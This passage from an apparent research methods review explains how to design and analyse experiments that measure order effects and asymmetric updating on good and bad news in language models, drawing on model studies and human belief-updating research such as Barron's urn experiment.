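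The researchers tested the designs on seven open models with six-option exam questions. They took the average answer over all 720 option orders as the target, and measured how much of the variation due to order remained after averaging over six orders. For Qwen3.8-27B, six random orders left 16.6%, rotation 13.5%, three random orders with their reversals 12.0% and the Williams design 5.2%. The Williams design beat rotation on all seven models, but its gain in accuracy was only 0.69 percentage points and missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Their test of whether circular preferences explain rotation's poor results was inconclusive.

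Yuan and Yuan also prove that a check for order effects that uses the same orders as the average will miss exactly the effects that averaging did not remove. Agreement between rotations therefore can't show that rotation was enough. Their experiments used answer options and candidate responses, so the percentages may not hold for pieces of evidence, but the mathematics applies to any list of distinct texts.

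The benefit of a Williams design over random orders depends on how uneven the position weights are. In simulations by Li and Ding with six items, the design raised the chance of identifying the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose ratings depended strongly on position. They found no gain for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose ratings hardly depended on position. The design is most useful when there are many texts and little money for prompts. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams design to present ten therapeutic frameworks to language models in ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders, and ran each order three times.

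Williams designs leave some features of the order of good and bad news unbalanced. The four prompts in the table never use + − − + or − + + −. Because a text can't follow itself, the next report is of the opposite kind in eight places and of the same kind in only four. In *Counterbalancing for Serial Order Carryover Effects in Experimental Condition Orders*, Brooks proposes a method that treats conditions as points in a graph and lets a condition appear more than once, including twice in a row. With two kinds of report there are four possible steps from one to the next, and the sequence + + − − + takes each of them once. This sequence has one more favourable report than unfavourable, so its complement, − − + + −, is needed too.

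### Moving one signal

Complement pairs cancel the position weights but don't reveal their values. To measure the weights, the experimenter can move one test signal and keep the rest of the prompt constant. Igoe and colleagues did this by placing the test signal first, fourth, seventh and tenth.

A test for valence effects needs two versions of the signal. Suppose three of the four reports reach no verdict, and the report in position k is either favourable or unfavourable. Write L⁺ₖ and L⁻ₖ for the two final judgments, and L⁰ for the judgment when all four reports are neutral. If the position has weight wₖ, then

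$$L^+_k-L^0=0.693\,\alpha w_k,\qquad L^0-L^-_k=0.693\,\beta w_k$$

Dividing the first by the second gives α/β, because both signals were in the same position and wₖ cancels. With four positions, this takes nine prompts, including the one with only neutral reports. If the ratio is about the same in every position, that is good evidence that the valence effect doesn't depend on order. If it is 1.5 in last place and 1 elsewhere, good news has extra weight only when it is recent, which a single overall average would hide.

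The main limitation is that nothing in these prompts contradicts the test signal. Sarnoff moved a card through a sequence in which the other three cards all pointed the other way. Among the minority of participants whose answers depended on order, final estimates were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contradicting card came last. Its position made almost no difference when it came earlier. A test with neutral neighbours could have missed this, so the experimenter should repeat the test with reports that disagree with the signal. To keep the comparison fair, the favourable signal should appear among unfavourable reports and the unfavourable signal among favourable ones.

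### Changing what counts as good news

Even with perfectly balanced orders, an experiment shows only that the model responds differently to reports of success and reports of failure. The difference may come from the wording or an optimistic starting belief rather than from the model's preferences. Coutts found an asymmetry in people even when they had no stake in the outcome.

The experimenter therefore needs a *value-neutral control*, a version of the task with the same reports and probabilities but no reason to prefer either outcome. The main prompt casts the model as the proposal's author, and the control prompt casts it as an assessor whose pay doesn't depend on the result. If the asymmetry is equally large in both versions, the author's stake didn't cause it.

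A stronger comparison adds a third version, in which the model is the author of a rival proposal that wins if this one fails. A report of success is now bad news, although its text hasn't changed. Let A be the average log odds over a complement pair, c the part that comes from wording and other fixed causes, and v the part that comes from the stake. If the two stakes are equally strong,

$$A_{\text{author}}=c+v,\qquad A_{\text{rival}}=c-v,\qquad v=\tfrac12\,(A_{\text{author}}-A_{\text{rival}})$$

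For example, if A is 0.5 for the author and 0.1 for the rival, v is 0.2 and c is 0.3. More than half of the author's apparent good-news bias would then not come from the stake.

Each version has to be run with all the orders, because a change of role can also change the position weights. Suppose the model discounts earlier reports with γ = 0.8 when it is the author and weighs every report equally when it is the assessor. With the single order − − + +, it answers 61% as the author and 50% as the assessor. The 11-point gap looks like a good-news bias caused by having a stake, even though the model treats good and bad reports alike in both roles. If the order + + − − is run as well, the author's average over the two orders is 50%, the same as the assessor's.

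The role may also change the model's starting belief, since authors tend to be confident about their own proposals. The experimenter should state the same prior in every version and also ask for a judgment without showing any reports. Subtracting that judgment doesn't fully correct for the starting belief if the model discounts its prior along with older evidence, but the regression can account for this discounting.

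### Barron's experiment

Barron's *Belief updating* applied this logic to people, testing whether a financial stake alone makes them respond more to good news than to bad. Its 222 participants, in London and Berlin, judged which of two simulated urns a computer had chosen. One urn contained five blue balls and three red, and the other three blue and five red. In each of five rounds, participants learned a different prior probability for the mostly blue urn (1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6) and then saw five balls drawn with replacement. They stated a probability before the first draw and after each one.

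Only the rewards differed between the groups. Participants in the control group received £0.10 whichever urn was the right one. Participants in the other two groups received £10 if the right urn was the mostly blue one and £0.10 if it wasn't, so a blue ball was good news for them. Everyone could also earn money for accurate probabilities.

Barron's simplest test used only the first draw, so signal order could not affect the result. Under Bayes' rule, someone with a prior of 1/6 for the mostly blue urn who sees a blue ball should move to 25%. Someone with a prior of 5/6 who sees a red ball should move to 75%, which leaves 25% for the other urn. The two situations are mirror images, so the first person's probability for the mostly blue urn should match the second person's probability for the other urn if people update symmetrically, even if they don't follow Bayes' rule. This is a complement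 pair in which both the prior and the signal are reversed.

Barron made 45 comparisons of this kind, within and between the groups, and found no difference that was significant at the 5% level. Estimates based on all five draws agreed. In every group, the responses to blue and red balls were close to Bayesian on average and didn't differ significantly. Individuals varied a lot, but no sizeable subgroup consistently favoured good news. The main analysis left out rounds in which a participant updated in the wrong direction, but the full sample gave similar results.

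This is good evidence against a large effect of money on updating, though a small effect could have gone undetected. The evidence also doesn't cover beliefs about oneself, where some studies have found that people give good news more weight than bad news.

Barron also had to account for the possibility that participants' stated probabilities differed from their beliefs. A participant who would receive £10 from the mostly blue urn could hedge by stating a lower probability for it, which would raise the accuracy payment if the other urn was right. The two groups with a stake had identical rewards, but one saw a payment table that made this opportunity obvious, and that group stated lower probabilities. To correct for this, all participants also gave probabilities for 20 events whose chances they knew, such as a 75% chance that a random number would fall between 1 and 75. After the correction,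 the two groups' beliefs were similar.

Experiments on language models need a similar check. A model in the role of an author may state a high probability because authors promote their proposals, even if it gave the favourable reports no extra weight. The experimenter can test for this by asking the model, in the same role, about events with known chances. If it answers 80% for an event with a 75% chance, the role affects its answers even when there is no evidence to weigh.

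Barron's participants presumably wanted £10, but a reward or role that exists only in the prompt may not give a model a preference between outcomes. If the asymmetry doesn't change with the stake, the model may update symmetrically, or it may never have preferred either outcome.

### Comparing the designs

For two reports on each side, a sensible default is to run all six orders in three versions of the task, with the model as the proposal's author, a rival or a neutral assessor. This takes 18 prompts per proposal, plus three without reports and some repetitions to measure random variation. For longer sequences, a new random complement pair for each proposal can replace the full set of orders. The prompt counts in the table are for one proposal with two reports on each side and one judgment at the end, though when to ask for the judgment is a separate choice.

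| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed with the valence effect | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | Nothing | Position weights, wording, starting belief | 1 |
| Alternation, + − + − | Nothing, though it reduces the effect of a steady trend | The rest of the trend, wording, starting belief | 1 |
| + − − + | Success against failure reports, if position weights follow a straight line | U-shaped and other curved weights, wording, starting belief | 1 |
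| An order and its reversal | Success against failure reports, if the model favours one end | U-shaped weights when both orders have the same kind of report at the ends, wording, starting belief | 2, or 1 if the order reads the same backwards |
| Complement pair | Success against failure reports in those two orders | Wording, starting belief | 2 |
| Every order | Success against failure reports, and how the difference varies with order | Wording, starting belief | 6 |
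| Random orders | The same average difference, approximately | Chance imbalance, wording, starting belief | 10 for a typical error of 2.3 points |
| Williams design | Success against failure reports, with each text's position and neighbours balanced | Effects specific to the two missing patterns, wording, starting belief | 4 |
| One signal at a fixed position | The weight of each kind of report at each position | Wording; it also misses effects of conflict between reports | 9 |
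| Every order, with three different stakes | The effect of the stake | Changes in starting belief or reporting that the role causes | 18 |

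## Choosing when to ask for the model's judgment

Even with balanced orders, the experimenter has to decide whether to ask for a probability only after all four reports or after each one. Each question and answer adds text to the context and may change how the model handles the evidence.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives one reason to expect this. It tested models on descriptions of objects moving between boxes, and trained simple classifiers to read the state of the boxes from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were almost 90% accurate for the box the prompt asked about, against about 50% for guessing. When they had to locate objects across all the boxes, they were less than 30% accurate, against 12% for guessing. The models seemed to gather the relevant facts when the question arrived rather than keep a running record. If they treat evidence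 the same way, a model that reads four reports in a row may never form an estimate after the second one. Asking for that estimate would then add a step the model wouldn't otherwise take.

### Four procedures

The table compares what the model can see when it gives its last judgment.

| Procedure | Context at the last judgment | Possible sources of order effects |
|---|---|---|
| One end judgment | All four reports | Position weights |
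| A judgment after each report in one conversation | All four reports, the repeated questions and the model's three earlier answers | Position weights, the division into turns, the earlier answers |
| Fresh prompts with the first one, two, three and four reports | All four reports | Position weights, which may change as the list grows |
| A fresh prompt with the previous belief and the new report | One probability and one report | Too much or too little weight on the stated belief |

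With a single *end judgment*, two prompts that differ only in order contain exactly the same text, which makes the result easy to interpret. But using an end judgment doesn't determine the direction of the order effect. In the end-judgment test of Igoe and colleagues, four model versions gave a lone result more weight when it came first, while in the legal experiment described below, models gave more weight to whatever came last.

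*Step-by-step judgments* in one conversation lose this advantage because the conversations then differ in the model's earlier answers as well as in the order of the reports. A model that updates correctly will have written 67% and 80% after two favourable reports, but 33% and 20% after two unfavourable ones. Suppose a model treats each earlier answer as slight extra evidence that the answer was right, and so multiplies its log odds by 1.1 before adding the next report. After two favourable and then two unfavourable reports, it ends at 58% instead of the correct 50%, which is primacy. If it instead counts a report one and a half times whenever the report contradicts its current view, it ends at 33%, which is recency.

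Fresh prompts avoid this problem. The experimenter sends one prompt with the first report, another with the first two, and so on, without including the model's earlier answers. The last prompt is identical to the end-judgment prompt, so the final answers should agree apart from random variation. *Elicitation Matters* recorded belief this way after each new point on a curve.

The change in the model's judgment from one fresh prompt to the next is harder to interpret than the final answer. Suppose the first and last reports in any prompt have a weight of 1.2 and those in between have 0.8. For + + − −, the third report seems to lower the log odds by 1.6 times the strength of one report. Its own weight accounts for 1.2 of that, and the other 0.4 comes from the second report, whose weight falls from 1.2 to 0.8 because it is no longer last.

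The fourth procedure gives the model only its previous belief and the new report. Every report then appears in the same place in the prompt, so differences in position can't affect the reports' weights. Order effects are still possible. If the model multiplies the log odds of the stated belief by 0.8 before adding each report, it ends at 39% after + + − −, the same as a model that discounts old reports in a long prompt. The procedure also leaves out the earlier reports, so the model can't detect that the third report only rewords the first.

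Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that searched for evidence on 100 questions. The agent scored 75.1 when it saw only its latest belief and newest search result, and 72.7 when it saw the full history, on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 4.4, so discarding the history may have helped and probably did little harm. But the agent's belief included a summary of the main evidence on each side, which preserves much more than a bare probability would.

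### The effect of turns and replies

A conversation can change a model's judgment even if the model never states one along the way. Samanta and colleagues gave models coin flips either in a fresh prompt or over many turns, with "Noted." as the model's reply to each flip. They read each judgment from the probabilities of the answer tokens and didn't add it to the conversation. Small models still gave visibly different estimates in the two formats, but the gap shrank as models got larger.

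For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the largest gap, the average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per turn, 15 with ten flips per turn and 18 with all 100 flips in one message. The researchers found no such effect when each turn contained a self-contained item. Reports on a proposal are closer to those items than to single coin flips, so splitting them across turns may matter less.

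Replies with real content can do more damage. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B maths problems in three formats. The model solved 90% when it received the original problem, 87% when it received the same information as a list of fragments in one message, and only 66% when the fragments arrived over several turns and it replied to each. The larger Qwen3-14B showed a similar drop, from 93% for the list to 72% for the conversation.

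Lin and colleagues then replaced Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length. Its predictions moved closer to those it made from the original problem, which suggests that the content of the replies was partly responsible for the difference. But an early answer to half a maths problem is usually a bad guess, whereas 80% is the correct estimate after two favourable reports, so the content of earlier replies may do less harm when a model judges the proposal.

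Stating a belief along the way can also help. In another of Murphy's experiments, agents kept their full search history in both conditions, but wrote down an updated belief at each step in only one. This raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, with no clear change for GPT-5.4. Asking at each step can produce a different final judgment from the same evidence than asking once, though not necessarily a worse one.

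### One rating or two

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of an intermediate judgment in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with an introduction, a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), answering with only a number.

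Each trial randomly combined one case with one order of the two parts and one rating procedure. In the single-rating procedure, the model gave one rating at the end. In the double-rating procedure, it also gave a rating after the first part, and that rating stayed in the context. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials for each model with each of four sets of instructions, or 5,760 in total. They compared the models with 120 people from an earlier study, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, who had given 715 final ratings of the same cases.

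The next table gives the average final ratings with the basic instructions.

| Who rated | Number of ratings | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | 1 | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | 2 | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

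All three showed recency, and the gap was wider with two ratings than with one. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Random variation doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the average ratings were nearly the same when the researchers repeated the experiment at a lower temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less.

The extra rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, by 0.70 when the evidence of guilt came first and by 1.27 when it came last, so balancing the orders doesn't remove the effect. Averaged over the two orders, its ratings rose from about 4.2 to 5.1, compared with a change of about 0.15 for GPT-5.2 and close to zero for people. If GPT-4o had been playing the defendant's lawyer, for whom evidence of guilt is bad news, the extra rating would have made it look more sensitive to bad news. An experimenter who compares a stake condition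 with a neutral control therefore has to use the same rating procedure in both.

Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions: casting the model as an impartial legal expert, telling it to reason carefully, and telling it to be ready to justify its rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the order gap by 0.32, about a fifth. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the gap by 0.39, roughly doubling it. For each model, the other two changes made no reliable difference. The order effect remained under every set of instructions.

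None of the prompt changes reliably altered the effect of the second rating on GPT-4o. In GPT-5.2, the expert role and the instruction about justification both increased that effect. The researchers didn't ask for written reasoning because it could have contained intermediate judgments, so their results cover short instructions and not the longer reasoning that many current models do by default.

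The experiment doesn't separate the effect of judging guilt halfway through from the effect of answering an extra question. Bessis and colleagues suggest testing this with an intermediate question unrelated to guilt. If final ratings still change, the judgment isn't the cause.

### When the model sees its earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, isolated the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. In a second turn, the model received advice presented as coming from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%, and could change its answer. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left the first answer in the conversation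 or replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. The visible answer contained no new information about the city, but Gemma treated it as evidence that the answer was correct.

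The researchers ruled out two simple explanations. Gemma wasn't just copying its answer, because it usually changed a wrong answer that they had put in its place. On a trivial task about even numbers, it changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its real answer in only 8.8%. The effect also wasn't due to text in the prompt outweighing knowledge stored in the model's weights, because it was just as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

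The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then departed from that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the answer apparently matters less than whom the model attributes it to.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice raised it 1.1 times as much. If its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma switched answers more than half the time after advice with 50% accuracy, even though such advice is worthless. When the first answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have, after a correction for the confidence that seeing the answer added.

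When a model judges step by step, sticking to its earlier answer gives early evidence more weight (primacy), while overreacting to contradiction gives later evidence more weight (recency). In the legal experiment, sticking to the first rating would have narrowed the gap between the two orders, but the gap widened, so overreaction to the second part of the case may have been the stronger tendency. Neither tendency explains why GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders.

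The overreaction is also easy to mistake for a valence effect. Advice against the model's answer may look like bad news, but a model that had just estimated a 20% chance of success would overreact to a favourable report for the same reason. The complement order distinguishes the two explanations because it reverses which kind of report contradicts the model's current view. A bad-news bias would make unfavourable reports count for more in both orders.

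Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-4o and, as far as they could test it, in o1-preview. These models are old, and choosing between two latitudes is a firmer commitment than stating a probability, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in a current model that gives a probability such as 67%.

### Conflicting results on timing and newer models

In the legal experiment, the order gap widened with a second rating for both people and models, by 0.93 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. By contrast, *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) found that asking for judgments as evidence arrived, rather than only at the end, affected many models and people in opposite ways. It also found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors, whereas GPT-5.2's average order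 gap in the legal experiment was little more than a quarter of GPT-4o's.

The first disagreement may arise partly because the human results also vary. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Participants who gave a judgment after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Participants who judged only after each set of four showed no significant order effect, even though they also gave a judgment halfway through, much like people in the legal experiment's double-rating procedure, who showed a large order effect. Whether models behave in the opposite way to people therefore depends partly on which human experiment they are compared with.

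One possible explanation for the disagreement about newer models is that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, only two models from one company, are exceptions to a wider trend. Other recent results don't show a single trend. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently preferred whichever of two texts came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38, a much weaker bias. Both models are newer than GPT-4o-mini, whose bias fell between theirs.

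*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well across positions even without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.2 showed more position bias in other languages than in English. These tests didn't measure how models weigh evidence for and against an outcome, but the results make it unlikely that one rule holds for all newer models.

The measure of bias could also explain the difference. Suppose two models both have γ = 0.8, but the older one gives all evidence half the weight it should. Reversing + + − − changes the older model's answer by 11 percentage points and the newer model's by 22. The newer model looks twice as biased, although both give early reports the same weight relative to late ones. Dividing the order effect by the model's total response to evidence removes this difference:

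$$R=\frac{L_{--++}-L_{++--}}{L_{++++}-L_{----}}$$

Here L is the final log odds after the reports in the subscript. Both models have R = 0.22. Calculating R takes only two extra prompts, one with only favourable reports and one with only unfavourable ones. Running the same cases through older and newer models from several companies, with both rating procedures, would show whether the disagreement remains on this scale. Until that is tested, experimenters shouldn't assume that a newer model needs less balancing.

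### Which procedure to use

A single judgment at the end is the best default for measuring a valence effect. It keeps the model's own earlier answers out of the context, and it works with the complement pairs and complete sets of orders described above. Mixing end judgments with step-by-step judgments is risky because the two can show opposite asymmetries even when the reports and their order are the same.

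Fresh prompts, each adding one report to the previous list, are better for studying how a belief develops. If the reports differ only in their verdict, 18 prompts cover all six orders of two favourable and two unfavourable reports, because many orders begin the same way. The experimenter should analyse the whole sequence of judgments and not treat each change in judgment as the weight of the newest report.

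To study the updating rule itself, the experimenter can supply the previous belief and one new report. It's better to choose the beliefs in advance than to feed back the model's own answers, since an error in one answer would affect all the later ones. Eight prompts cover every step that a correct updater would take in the six orders. They form four mirrored pairs:

| Stated belief and new report | Mirror image | Correct answers |
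|---|---|---|
| 50%, favourable | 50%, unfavourable | 67% and 33% |
| 67%, favourable | 33%, unfavourable | 80% and 20% |
| 67%, unfavourable | 33%, favourable | 50% and 50% |
| 80%, unfavourable | 20%, favourable | 67% and 33% |

If the model treats success and failure alike, the two answers in each pair add up to 100%, even if it gives the stated belief too little weight. The prompt also has to attribute that belief to someone. Kumaran's results suggest that calling it "your previous estimate" may make the model reluctant to revise it, while attributing it to another forecaster may not. Running both versions would show how much the attribution matters.

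A running conversation is the right choice for predicting how an assistant will behave as a user brings it evidence over time, because its earlier answers will then be part of the context. Two control conditions help explain the result. In one, the model's reply to each report is "Noted."; in the other, it answers an unrelated question after each report. If the final judgment changes only when the model has estimated the chance of success along the way, those estimates probably caused the change. *ABBEL* (2025) used a similar comparison for agents that summarize their beliefs. One version kept the full history alongside the summaries, which separated the effect of writing a summary from that of losing the original evidence.

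Each condition also needs repeated runs in fresh contexts. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) asked some questions five times, each in a separate context, and followed others with four neutral requests to elaborate in the same conversation. The separate runs showed how much answers vary when no earlier answer is in the context.

Any additional questions, such as how likely a favourable report would be if the proposal were going to fail, should go in separate prompts. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that asking for such likelihoods before or after the prior and the final probability substantially changed the estimates of both models it tested.

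## Estimating order and valence effects together

Balanced orders cancel the position weights without measuring them. A regression can estimate the weights together with the valence effect and correct for orders that aren't perfectly balanced. But it can't make up for missing kinds of prompt. If every prompt contains four verdicts and ends with one judgment, the regression can't separate a valence effect from an optimistic starting belief, however large the dataset.

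### A weight for each position and valence

Let x⁺ᵢ be 1 if the report in position i is favourable and 0 otherwise, and let x⁻ᵢ be 1 if it is unfavourable and 0 otherwise. The model's final log odds are then

$$L=c+0.693\sum_i\left(a_i x_i^+-b_i x_i^-\right)+e$$

Here c is the log odds before any report, aᵢ is the weight of a favourable report in position i, bᵢ is the weight of an unfavourable report in that position, and e is random variation. An order effect is a difference in weight between positions, and a valence effect is a difference between aᵢ and bᵢ at the same position. Four positions give nine unknowns, which the experimenter would normally estimate by least squares.

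The trouble starts when every position always holds a verdict. Write vᵢ = +1 for a favourable report and −1 for an unfavourable one. Then x⁺ᵢ = (1 + vᵢ)/2 and x⁻ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ)/2, and substituting these gives

$$L=\Big[c+0.347\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\Big]+0.347\sum_i(a_i+b_i)\,v_i+e$$

The bracketed term is the same for every prompt, whatever the verdicts and their order, so it acts as an intercept. The data therefore determine only five numbers, this intercept and the four sums aᵢ + bᵢ. The intercept combines the starting belief with the whole asymmetry between good and bad news, so the data cannot separate them. For all 16 possible sequences of four verdicts, a model that starts at 50% and uses weights of 1.2 for good news and 0.8 for bad gives the same answers as one that starts at 63.5% and weighs every report correctly.

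The six orders of two favourable and two unfavourable reports determine even less. The vᵢ add up to zero in each of these orders, so adding the same amount to all four sums changes no prediction. The experimenter can estimate how much more one position weighs than another, but not how much any of them weighs. Adding a prompt with four favourable reports makes it possible to estimate the weights themselves, though the asymmetry remains part of the intercept.

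### Getting the asymmetry out of the intercept

One solution is to ask for a judgment with no reports and use that answer, L₀, in place of c. The rest of the bracket then gives the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over the positions. This assumes that the starting belief keeps its full weight after the model has read the reports, which is false under discounting. With γ = 0.8, a starting belief of 80% has log odds of 1.386, which shrink to 0.568 after four reports. Subtracting the full 1.386 makes a model with no bad-news effect appear to have a large one, with an average asymmetry of −0.59.

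In practice, starting beliefs get less than full weight. When Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current readings fixed and raised the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by only 26 points. If the answers were centred on 50%, the stated belief had about a quarter of its full weight. A low weight may be sensible when fresh readings are available. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how narratives shape people's beliefs, also estimated a weight below one on the previous belief in every condition. It's safer to vary the stated prior across prompts and estimate its weight in the regression.

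Another solution is to replace some verdicts with neutral reports. Both x⁺ᵢ and x⁻ᵢ are then zero at that position, so the data can determine aᵢ and bᵢ separately. This assumes that a neutral report has no effect of its own and doesn't change the weight of its neighbours. If the model treats a neutral report as slightly bad news, worth −0.1 in log odds, the estimate of aᵢ − bᵢ is too high by 0.29. Neutral text seems possible in some tasks. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, neutral evidence left the estimated risk unchanged, and redundant evidence moved it by 0.74 points on average. In a report on a proposal, leaving out its prospects may affect the model's estimate more.

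Varying the number of reports also works, because a position that is empty in some prompts holds neither kind of report there. This assumes that length changes nothing else. The experimenter must also decide whether to match the second of three reports with the second or the third of four. A wrong choice doesn't harm the asymmetry estimate if every prompt has its complement, since it affects good and bad news equally. A more serious problem is that the starting belief fades with each report. With γ = 0.8, a starting belief of 80% contributes 0.887 to the log-odds after two reports but 0.568 after four, so longer prompts seem to contain more bad news.

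### Regression on the previous belief

For step-by-step judgments, economists usually use a regression that goes back to a 1980 paper by David Grether. It explains each judgment by the one before it and the newest signal:

$$L_t=\gamma L_{t-1}+0.693\,(\alpha x_t^+-\beta x_t^-)+e_t$$

For a model that discounts earlier signals with γ = 0.8 and reads + + − −, the joint estimate gives γ = 0.8 and equal weights on good and bad news (α = β = 1). The raw changes in belief made bad news appear to weigh 1.36 times as much as good news.

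The equation has no constant because, as Coutts explains, every step brings exactly one of the two kinds of signal. The regression therefore can't separate a constant shift in beliefs from a good-news bias, which is another form of the identification problem. If a model raises its log odds by 0.1 whenever someone asks, whatever the report, the estimate of α rises by 0.144 and the estimate of β falls by the same amount.

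Coutts estimated α at 0.59 and β at 0.78 when participants had a stake in the event, and 0.58 and 0.81 when they had none. Having a stake moved α − β by about 0.05 towards good news, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mix of signals mattered far more and reversed which weight was larger, which a single pair of weights cannot show. Participants who saw one affirmative and two negative signals had an α of 0.43 and a β of 0.83, while those who saw two affirmative and one negative had 0.80 and 0.56.

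The weight a model gives to new signals can also change during a sequence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games and inferred the models' beliefs about their opponents from the models' internal activity. They regressed the changes in belief on the correct changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was about 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later. If most of the favourable signals come early, part of such a decline will appear as a good-news effect in a regression with constant weights.

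A further difficulty is that the previous belief is an outcome of the same process. Suppose the model reacts strongly to reports on some proposals and weakly on others. The strong reactions also produce more extreme previous beliefs, and a pooled regression can credit the belief with what is really a stronger reaction to the reports. Sarnoff shows that using the Bayesian belief as an instrument, a stand-in meant to remove this bias, doesn't recover the average weights either. It's possible to avoid the previous belief altogether by substituting the equation into itself, which leaves only the starting belief and the signals:

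$$L_t=\gamma^tL_0+0.693\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-i}\,(\alpha x_i^+-\beta x_i^-)+e_t$$

Sarnoff fitted a version of this with weights that varied between people. The approach suits language models well because the experimenter chooses all the signals and knows them exactly.

### Whether the previous belief summarizes the past

Grether's regression assumes *prior sufficiency*, meaning that a person's or model's response to a new signal depends on their current belief but not on how they arrived at it. Someone who reaches 80% after two reports should respond to a third exactly as if the instructions had given 80% as the starting belief.

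Sarnoff tested this on people, using two kinds of task. In the sequential task, participants saw four cards from an unknown deck and gave a probability after each. They could still see the earlier cards but not their earlier answers. In the one-shot task, the same participants received a stated prior, between 50% and 95%, and said what they would believe after one card of either colour. Sarnoff then matched each sequential judgment to the one-shot judgment with the same prior and card. Under prior sufficiency, the two judgments should agree, whatever rule the person uses.

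When the prior was 50% and the last card agreed with the majority, sequential judgments were more extreme than one-shot judgments. With cards that were right 60% of the time, the gap was 3.8 points after three cards and 6.9 points after four. With cards that were right 80% of the time, the gaps were 4.1 and 13.6 points. Participants who showed no order effect had these gaps too. Those who overreacted to a contradicting last card reacted much less to the same card in the one-shot task, so a fixed response to the current belief can't explain their order effect.

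The one-shot tasks always came second, so practice or the change of format could explain some of the difference. Sarnoff's other test makes that less likely. It compared four cards from a 50% prior with three cards from a 60% prior, where the higher prior exactly made up for the missing card. Among people who had correctly answered 60% after the first card, final judgments were still 4 to 9 points higher than in the group that started from the stated 60%. People also gave higher answers after three cards in favor and one against than after only two in favor, although the evidence is equally strong. They seem to have judged the whole collection of cards instead of adding the latest one to a running total.

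The regression therefore fit poorly. In 11 of 12 sequences, it underestimated the share of the most common answer by at least 10 points, and adding a separate weight for contradicting cards improved the fit only a little. The matched comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any formula.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models either a record of coin flips or a summary of the counts, then added the same new flips to both. They measured how many new flips the old belief was worth by comparing how much the old and new evidence affected the final answer. A Bayesian would give 64 old flips the same weight as 64 new ones in either form. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new flips when shown the record and 9 to 151 when shown the summary, and the largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first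 reasoned in writing and noted the counts, the values were 58 to 67 in both forms. At least when a model doesn't reason first, its current answer isn't enough to predict how easily new evidence will change it.

An experimenter can test prior sufficiency, the assumption that the previous belief summarizes the past, by adding earlier reports to Grether's regression. If the assumption holds, the coefficients on those reports should be zero. Coutts ran such a test and found small departures. But if the stated belief is a rounded or noisy version of the model's real tendency, earlier reports will help predict the next answer even when prior sufficiency holds.

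The wrong formula for memory can produce a false valence effect. If a model gives reports that contradict its current belief 1.5 times the normal weight, Grether's regression fits its answers to + + − − perfectly with α = 1 and β = 1.5, and the model appears to overweight bad news. Adding the complement order, − − + +, removes the false effect when the starting belief is 50%, although the regression still misdescribes the model's memory.

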